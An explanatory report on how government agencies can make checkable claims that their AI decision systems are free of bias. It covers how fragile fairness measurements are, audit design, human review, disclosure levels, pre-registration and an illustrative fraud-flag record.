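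The fairness score was the largest gap between racial groups in either true positive or false positive rates, from 0 (no gap) to 1. In 94.51% of cases, a model's best and worst scores under different evaluations differed by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

Very small groups probably account for much of this huge spread. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the training data, and an error rate based on a handful of people can easily be 0% or 100%. Some of the 28 evaluations would also be hard to justify for a national system, but an agency could still describe any of them as a test for racial bias.

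The mix of test cases also affects the result. Some studies had reported that language models, given carefully chosen examples, could make fairer predictions about income, credit and reoffending. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that those studies had used artificially balanced test sets, with equal numbers from each group and outcome. Fairness scores were between 36.2% and 138.4% better on balanced sets than on realistic ones. Testers often have good reason to include extra cases from a small group, but they must then weight the results to match the real population, as Yorke did for rare topics.

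The layout of a question can change a chatbot's answer. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, put standard bias questions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 22 layouts, which differed only in how they listed the answer options and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. On one set of questions about sexual orientation, GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 in one layout and +0.005 in another, on a scale where 0 means no measured bias. A vendor could publish the second score and honestly describe the test as a recognised benchmark.

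Layout typically explained more than half of the variation in scores, though the variation itself may be small. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) separated the effect of wording from chance more carefully. Eight models judged 200 stereotype statements, and in 17.1% of cases a model changed its answer across five equivalent wordings. With three answers per statement, 10.5% of cases changed when the wording varied and 6.3% changed when it stayed the same. More than half of the instability therefore also appeared when the researchers repeated the same wording.

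Gan and colleagues also found a remedy that requires no extra questions. Using a single template for every question produced bias scores that were wrong by 10.6 points on average, judged against a broader set of conditions. Spreading the same number of questions at random over many templates cut the error to 1.9 points.

Newer models can still give different results when the same test is repeated. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), researchers had models score the same CVs seven times and used a cut-off score to label each applicant as a fit or not. For GPT-6 Luna, up to 6.0% of the labels changed between runs, depending on the cut-off. Another model gave the same scores every time, so an agency has to measure the variation in its own system.

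### Whether a tester can get the answer they want

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Researchers increasingly use language models to label texts and then compare the labels across groups. An agency might do the same to check whether complaints from one ethnic group mention rude staff more often. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and several prompt wordings, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

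Someone free to choose among these models and wordings could have produced a "significant" difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed, and could have hidden 98.1% of the real differences. The second figure is more worrying for bias claims, because an agency usually wants to find no difference. Even with the best models tested, a reasonable setup chosen without any intent to mislead led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

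More machine-made labels did not solve the problem. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction. But a sample that small will miss many real differences.

The choice of model to grade the answers can also change the result. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had several models judge the same medical advice, and some pairs of judges led to opposite, statistically significant conclusions about the effect of a patient's writing style. Differences by gender and race were not significant.

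Some technical choices matter less. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records and cut-off the same and changed only how the computer did the arithmetic. With strict settings, none of 204,204 decisions by a small language model changed on any of three kinds of chip. Slightly coarser rounding changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, and only some of the people affected were the same on both. The rounding did not change the verdict of any test they had planned in advance.

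Heavier compression, which organisations use to run models more cheaply, changed some verdicts. In one test, a larger model classified people as employed or not, with a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between men and women. The uncompressed model failed with a gap of 5.67 points, and a compressed version passed with 4.17. But the compressed version also selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the uncompressed one. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the compressed one also failed, with a gap of 5.41 points. They do not claim that compression made the model fairer.

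The uncertainty interval around the original 5.67 ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the sample was too small to settle whether the gap exceeded 5. At the cut-offs fixed in advance, every result in the study that changed between pass and fail had an interval that included the limit. Baumann and colleagues similarly found most errors among results close to the threshold for statistical significance. An agency can therefore use a large sample and an equivalence test to protect itself against the effects of many small technical choices, but not against a tester who merges groups or drops inconvenient cases.

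It also would not help against repeated attempts. If one test has a 5% chance of passing a system whose true gap is exactly at the limit, running eight independent tests and publishing the best result raises that chance to 34%. Tests that reuse the same claimants are not independent, so the real figure would differ. Readers cannot judge it without knowing how many tests were run.

### Passing an audit and behaving differently in use

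The experiments so far assume that the tested system is the one in use. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyzes mathematically what happens when a company shows an auditor one model and then uses another. An audit covers a finite number of cases, so two models can agree on all of them but differ elsewhere. Larger audits and tighter limits reduce the room for such a switch but do not eliminate it.

A dishonest organisation might also influence which cases are tested. According to *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), a sample can look representative and meet a fairness limit even when the full data fail to meet it. The paper recommends that auditors choose large samples themselves and keep access to the full data.

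Both papers are about what is possible, and neither shows how often it happens. It is probably more common for a vendor to update its software with no intent to deceive and for nobody to repeat the test. An auditor would catch both cases by keeping a copy of the tested version, drawing a random sample of real decisions some months later and running those cases through the copy. If the copy's decisions differ from the real ones by more than the normal variation between runs, the audit no longer describes the system in use.

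### Whether human reviewers correct bad advice

Many agencies answer concerns about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. DWP did so for its benefits model, and OPM's hiring memo relies on the same point. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a public register entry stressing that caseworkers have the final say over a decision-support tool, and called this a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

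*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of real applicants and chose one from each pair for a small paid task or loan. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

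The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without AI they had tended to favour women, but with the discriminatory model they favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

They did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Frequent overrides are therefore poor evidence that reviewers remove bias, because people can reject plenty of advice and still shift their choices toward it.

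*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger effect for race. The researchers gave 528 people simulated AI recommendations about equally qualified men for 16 jobs. With no AI or neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With biased AI, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026).

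Evidence from real work is more mixed. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a recruitment platform and found that human selection improved gender fairness. On a measure where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. These recruiters were doing their normal jobs, so the result is a serious objection to the idea that oversight never works.

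Judges also depart from algorithmic advice fairly often, following a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time in one trial reviewed in *Man and machine* (2026). In a study of sentencing, the defendant's race was one predictor of when judges departed from the advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. The review also cites an analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias.

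In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting emissions data from company reports. They corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort. An agency that requires a written reason for overriding its software, but none for agreeing with it, may therefore be discouraging corrections.

Warnings about bias might help people make fairer decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts make mock parole decisions. The participants showed less sex and ethnic bias when they saw AI advice with a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the charts came from a random number generator, and the advice was balanced. The experiment suggests that a warning can make people more careful, but it doesn't show that they can tell which advice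 is biased.

The EU requires the provider of an AI system to make reviewers aware of over-reliance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the organisation using the system controls many of the causes of over-reliance, such as working conditions and motivation. A provider's test of its interface therefore cannot support an agency's claim about its own staff. The agency could run the planted-error test suggested earlier for hiring and report the results separately for each group of applicants.

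### What to fix before a test and repeat after an update

The experiments add several items to the ten parts of a checkable claim. The tester should write them down before seeing any results.

| Decide before the test | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|
| Exact wording and layout of prompts, preferably many versions | The agency reports the most flattering wording |
| Number of runs and how to combine them | One lucky run becomes the result |
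| Rules for leaving out cases or merging groups | Hard cases or badly treated groups disappear |
| The person or model that grades the answers | A different grader would reverse the finding |
| Software and hardware settings | The test describes a version that the agency does not run |
| Every setup the agency intends to try | Readers see only the best of many attempts |

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering these choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. Zhang and Chu would have the auditor, not the audited body, decide which technical setups count. An agency can still change its plan for a good reason, such as a mistake in the data, as long as it publishes both results.

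After an update, the agency should first run the old test cases through the new version. Suppose versions 4 and 5 of the fraud flag both pick out 10% of honest older claimants and 8% of younger ones, and each flags 900 of the 10,000 people in the test. If version 5 flags 150 people whom version 4 cleared, and clears 150 whom version 4 flagged, the gap between age groups is unchanged but 300 people get a different result. The agency should report both the gap and the number of changed results. It also needs new test cases from time to time, because claimants change and a vendor may have tuned its software to the old cases.

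Zhang and Chu would reopen an audit after a change to the chip, its driver or the software that runs the model, even if the model stays the same. An agency that rents a model over the internet often cannot see such changes. It can ask the vendor for a fixed version and rerun a small set of cases every week. If two runs normally disagree on about 3% of answers, as in Yorke's repeats, 9% disagreement one week would suggest that something has changed and the agency should rerun the full test. A small set could easily miss a change that affects only one group, so the agency would still need to repeat the full test on a schedule.

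The test of human reviewers needs repeating too. Staff who caught 45 of 50 planted errors in version 4 may have learned to recognise its typical mistakes, and version 5 may make different ones.

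## What must be disclosed for an outsider to check a claim

An agency could fix all these choices in advance, repeat its test after every update and still publish only the words "tested for bias". Whether outsiders can prove a claim wrong depends on what the agency releases and to whom.

### Five levels of disclosure

| What the agency discloses | What an outsider could then refute | Who could hold it |
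|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | That a test took place | The public |
| A summary result, such as a gap of 2 points | That the result met the agency's limit or fits its other statements | The public |
| Counts of right and wrong flags in each group | The agency's arithmetic and margin of error, and any claim of "no bias" on a metric it left out | The public, if the groups are large |
| The test cases, or a chance to query the system | The counts themselves, and claims about other groups | Accredited auditors, inspectors general, approved researchers |
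| A right to re-test the system in use | That the published result still describes it | Inspectors general, auditors named in a contract, experts appointed by a court |

The counts add the most for the least effort. With four numbers per group, a reader can calculate every error rate and its margin of error without seeing anyone's file. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such counts in 2021 to examine the tax authority's fraud algorithm for childcare benefits. The Institute had no data on individuals and could not query the algorithm, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

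Data on individuals let an auditor ask more questions, but they easily become misleading when cases or inputs are removed. Zaccour and colleagues trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict which of 221,702 people in New York State had public health insurance. They audited each model with good data, then repeated the audit with worse data. Where the true gap between Black and white parolees was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed a gap in the wrong direction, as did a quarter of samples of 500. Auditors who had to query the model without one of its important inputs could miss a large gap altogether. An agency that hands over data should therefore state how many cases and which inputs it has removed.

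Some auditors have worked without the agency's cooperation. Researchers obtained individual records from an Immigration and Customs Enforcement risk tool through court orders. In France, the campaign group La Quadrature du Net rebuilt the family benefit agency's fraud model and tested it on invented claimants. The auditor's knowledge of the original limits how good a rebuilt model can be, and in the simulations a rebuilt model also required much more data.

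The EU already gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms, which must justify any refusal. Zaccour and colleagues suggest extending this approach to public bodies. This would help at DWP, where people who asked for the same documents got different answers.

### What vendors disclose when agencies ask

An agency can't pass on evidence that its vendor never gave it. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, mostly state and local, tries to obtain this evidence with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that vendors must complete to join the coalition. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (April 2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

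The vendors described the purpose of their products much better than their performance. On a three-point scale for transparency, 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark for describing the intended use, while 22 got the lowest mark for describing the training data. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a metric. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another answered the question about performance by citing the time its customers saved writing reports. No vendor reported a result on publicly available test data, so nobody could repeat any of the tests.

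Agencies wanted to use the forms to decide whether a product was good enough and what risks it carried. Vendors often treated them as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable list. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate. Many agencies therefore rely on security certificates instead, which don't cover bias.

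Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. This helps a buyer, who can ask what "internal testing" involved, but not people outside the agency, who won't hear the reply unless the agency publishes it. If the form required counts by group, it would at least be obvious when a vendor had none.

A vendor might instead quote a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. This would be weak evidence for AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps with little supervision. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, January 2026) sets out criteria for benchmarks that could guide a public body. The tasks should be realistic, link together into a whole process and come from public-sector work, and the benchmark should also report cost and fairness.

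None of the more than 1,300 papers met all the criteria. Cost appeared in 20.7% of them, fairness in 1.9%, and both in only one. Eight benchmarks tested linked tasks from public-sector work, in areas such as courts and climate finance.

The exact counts are uncertain because a language model classified the papers. When Rystrøm and colleagues labelled 54 papers themselves, they often disagreed with the model about whether the tasks formed a process. They argue that the model generally applied looser criteria than they did, so it is unlikely to have missed a complete benchmark. But it classified only 15% of papers as public-sector work, compared with their 24%, so it may have missed a few. The shortage of fairness results is too large for such errors to explain. An agency that wants to make a claim about bias in an agent will almost certainly have to run its own test.

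### Registering the test before running it

An agency can prove that it chose its threshold before seeing the result by filing its test plan with an outside body that dates the plan and keeps the original. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) recommends this so that nobody can adjust a threshold to fit the outcome, but it does not test the proposal.

*Qistas* (2026), a method for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, goes further. Its plan, on a public registry since 29 October 2026, lists what the test will not cover. Agencies should publish such a list too. An agency that had to say in advance that it would not compare ethnic groups could not later omit the comparison unnoticed. In the first field test, human reviewers with a checklist found faults in the test questions that a structural check could not detect. Registration would not have caught those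 faults either. As *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out, a researcher can register a poor metric or an unrepresentative dataset.

Other fields have tried registration for longer, with mixed results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of heart treatments. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit. Trials published later, when registration had become normal, were less likely to show one. Medical research changed in other ways over the same period, so registration may not fully explain the difference. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that registered studies reported positive results as often as unregistered ones but had larger samples, which would improve bias claims too.

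An agency also should not register a limit just because another agency used it. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated decisions about people in different cities. Even a fair system produces some gap by chance, and the size of that gap depends on where different groups live. A threshold set in one population and applied to another wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems, although the target was 5%. Setting the threshold separately for each population cut this to between 3.4% and 6.2%.

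The correction also reduced the share of unfair systems that the audit caught, from 27.4% to 22.4%. Both figures are low, so passing such an audit would be weak evidence of fairness. Jafta and colleagues would standardise the procedure for setting the threshold and let the threshold itself vary. Before the test, the regulator would decide who counts as comparable and which regional differences are legitimate, and the auditor would then calculate the threshold. This approach applies to thresholds that separate bias from chance. A limit based on how much harm is tolerable, like the fraud flag's 3 points, is a policy choice, and two agencies could reasonably use the same limit.

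### Keeping old versions of a claim

Registration protects only the test plan, and an agency can still rewrite its public entry afterwards. Das and colleagues propose four changes to the US inventories:

- Each system would keep the same identifier every year, with links if an agency renames, splits or merges it.
- Old answers and retired entries would stay visible, with a log of changes to the questions.
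- An agency moving a system into or out of a high-risk category would state both categories, the office responsible, the evidence, and whether the system, the rules or only the record had changed.
- A missing answer would carry a label, such as "update pending", "no longer required" or "withheld by law".

Nobody has tried all of these disclosures together, but the inventories contain cases where they would have helped. The Justice Department described the output of Accurint, a commercial search tool, identically in 2024 and 2025, but moved it out of the rights-impacting category using a sentence it also used for 31 other systems. PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. One Justice Department office classed it as high-impact and another did not. A shared identifier would have made the conflict easy to find, and a required reason would have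 made one of the offices explain its classification.

Canada has a good opportunity to adopt these ideas when it replaces its first register, which it is due to do by the end of 2026. If it publishes the new edition without identifiers and the old text, researchers will have to match the entries by hand, as they did in the US.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

An assurance case puts the claim, argument and evidence in one document. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), about a computer model of UK airspace, breaks a broad goal into narrower "property claims", each with its own evidence. The UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute recommend a similar structure for explaining AI decisions, according to *DEMM-Bench* (2026).

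For the fraud flag, the broad goal might be "The flag treats older claimants fairly", and one property claim might be that the gap in false positive rates is under 3 points. The counts are the evidence. In its argument, the government has to explain why fairness here requires equal treatment in wrongful flags, and why last year's claims resemble this year's. A critic can accept the counts and dispute either step.

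In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a government pilot that used GPT-4o to replace one of the two people who score each contract bid. There is no correct score for a bid, so they claimed only that the new process was "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. In a trial with 200 artificial bids, the AI and a human reviewer were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Both figures were below the 5% limit the team had set in advance.

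The trial shows that a government team can state a limit and report a result against it. But the figures support only the claim that the process is reliable, not the claim that it is fair, since two reviewers who agree may both favour large suppliers. The structure makes this gap easy to see because a reader can look for the evidence under "fair" and ask for a number. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the process, but 200 artificial bids cannot justify that conclusion.

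### A complete record for the fraud flag

The record below replaces "tested for bias" with a full public entry. The agency, the system and every figure are invented for illustration.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Record | FF-004, version 2, 20 April 2026. Version 1, of 15 January, remains online |
| Change since version 1 | Results added |
| System | Fraud flag version 4, trained on claims from 2021 to 2024, with a cut-off score of 0.70 |
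| Use | Choosing benefit claims for a manual check. Staff may not stop a payment because of the flag alone |
| Impact category | High-impact, unchanged |
| Claim | The false positive rate for claimants over 60 is less than 3 percentage points above the rate for younger claimants |
| Test plan | Lodged with the inspector general on 15 January 2026, before the agency drew the sample. No departures from the plan |
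| Sample | Claims from 2025, drawn at random in each age group until each had 5,000 honest claimants. No exclusions. The vendor has not seen these claims |
| Reference outcome | A full investigation by two people who could not see the flag. They disagreed on 4% of claims, and a third person decided those |
| Not compared | Ethnicity (the agency has data for 12% of claimants) and disability (no data) |
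| Metric | Difference in false positive rates |
| Limit and reason | 3 points, because the agency will accept at most 3,000 extra checks per 100,000 honest older claimants |
| Pass rule | The upper one-sided 95% confidence bound must be below the limit |
| Result, March 2026 | 10% for older claimants and 8% for younger ones. The gap is 2 points and the upper bound 2.94. Passed |
| Number of tests | One, with no other settings tried |
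| Staff review | Staff caught 45 of 50 planted errors |
| Who tested | The agency's statisticians. The inspector general's staff recounted the results from the files |
| Access | The public can see this record and the counts. Accredited auditors can see the files and re-test the software |
| Next test | March 2027, or before a new version goes live |
| If the flag fails | The agency suspends it within five working days |
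| Responsible official | Director of benefit payments |

The agency would publish these counts with the record:

| | Younger claimants | Claimants over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, flagged | 400 | 500 |
| Honest, not flagged | 4,600 | 4,500 |
| Fraudulent, flagged | 333 | 750 |
| Fraudulent, not flagged | 223 | 500 |
| Total | 5,556 | 6,250 |

A reader can use the counts to check figures the agency did not highlight. For instance, 45% of the flags on younger claimants were correct, compared with 60% of those on older ones.

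Any of these three findings would prove part of the record false:

- An auditor reads the files and finds that ten flagged older claimants whom the agency recorded as fraudulent were honest. The upper bound rises to 3.12 points, so the flag should have failed.
- The inspector general's copy of the January plan has a limit of 2 points, so the agency changed the limit after seeing the result.
- Payment logs show that staff stopped payments to flagged claimants before anyone had checked their claims. The agency was using the flag for something it had ruled out.

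If a new test in September found a larger gap, the agency would have a reason to suspend the flag. The new result would not show that the March result was wrong, because the claimants may have changed between the tests.

The record is long, but an agency that has run a proper test already has nearly all of it.

### Privacy in small groups

If a table shows that a village has two claimants over 90 and that both committed fraud, it identifies them. The usual solution is to merge or hide small groups. Differential privacy is an alternative that adds random numbers to the counts, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular person is in the data.

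Zaccour and colleagues found that such noise rarely misled auditors if the sample was large. A setting that worked even for samples of 1,000 changes each count by two people on average. That moves a rate by 0.04 percentage points in a group of 5,000, but by 5 percentage points in a group of 40.

Noise can still change the outcome when a result is close to the limit. In the invented example, three more wrongful flags on older claimants would make the fraud flag fail. The agency should therefore use the true counts to decide whether the flag passed, state how much noise it added to the published counts, and let an auditor confirm the result.

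Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, are not a safe substitute for the real records. In the simulations, all four methods of generating synthetic data made real gaps look smaller, and one made the gaps disappear. An agency could release such data in good faith and still mislead the people who used them.

Restricted access solves most of the privacy problem because an auditor bound by confidentiality can work with the real files, but a group of 40 people is still too small to test.

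### Fraudsters, secrecy and trade secrets

DWP usually justifies secrecy by citing the risk of helping fraudsters. That risk does justify withholding the inputs, their weights and the cut-off score, so the invented agency should arguably remove its cut-off from the public record. Unlimited queries are also risky, since someone could change one answer at a time until the flag disappeared, but an agency can limit queries to approved auditors and log them.

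Claimants cannot change their age in response to published error rates, but they can misreport other characteristics. If the agency published that it misses most fraud among people who say they live alone, more people might falsely say they do. It could publish the rate of wrongful flags for that group and show the rate of missed fraud only to auditors.

Governments have refused even restricted access. The Dutch government did not allow a technical audit of SyRI, its welfare fraud system, according to Zaccour and colleagues. They note that financial companies also hold sensitive information and are routinely audited. A government can therefore keep information from the public and still show it to an auditor. But the public then has to trust the auditor, just as it must trust the regulator that relied on DWP's classified information. The auditor should at least publish the metric, the limit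 and the result.

Vendors worry more about competitors. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", meaning rivals can obtain documents through freedom of information requests. Another would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". Both concerns are credible, especially for small firms. But a table of right and wrong flags does not reveal how the software works, so a vendor that objects to publishing it may be protecting its reputation more than its methods. An agency can make publication a condition of the contract.

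Confidential access does not help if the vendor lacks the information. Many vendors build on another company's language model and don't know what data it was trained on. The agency can still test what the product does and should record the missing information as unknown.

### Cost

The invented test required 11,806 full investigations. At three hours each, they would take roughly 35,000 hours, or a year's work for about 20 people. A small agency could not spare the staff, and a large one might prefer to have them catch fraud.

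The agency could avoid most of this work by making a weaker claim. With a limit of 5 points instead of 3 and the same observed rates, it would need only about 490 honest claimants per group, which means roughly 1,160 investigations, or two people's work for a year. Readers could see the looser limit and decide whether it was acceptable. Agencies that already investigate random samples for other reasons could also reuse those results.

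Restricting access does not reduce these costs, and it adds others, such as accrediting auditors and supervising their work. Most of the expense is in the test, and publishing the counts afterwards costs very little, so cost is a weak reason to keep finished results private. It is a better reason to test fewer systems, starting with those that can do the most harm, and to state plainly which ones nobody has tested.

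### Legal exposure

The hardest objection to answer is that a published gap may be used in a lawsuit. An agency that expects this has a reason not to look for gaps, and its lawyers may advise it not to. New York employers who paid for audits but declined to post them seem to have reasoned similarly.

Private disclosure can make people more candid. One agency official told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had given an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the question was not a "gotcha". An agency might likewise be more willing to show a bad result to its inspector general than to a newspaper. But if the result stays there, the people wrongly flagged never learn that they have grounds to complain. People could hold Amsterdam to its promise about Smart Check because the city had made it in public.

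A law could combine the two approaches by requiring the test, so that agencies were no longer safer not knowing the result, and giving the agency perhaps 90 days to correct a problem before publishing the result. Courts could still order earlier disclosure for someone facing a penalty. The delay would leave some people exposed to a faulty flag, so the agency should have to suspend the flag at once if the harm was serious. No government is known to have tried this for AI, and some agencies would still try to have their systems classed as exempt. Agencies that were covered could no longer hide a bad result and would have a strong reason to fix the flag before the deadline.
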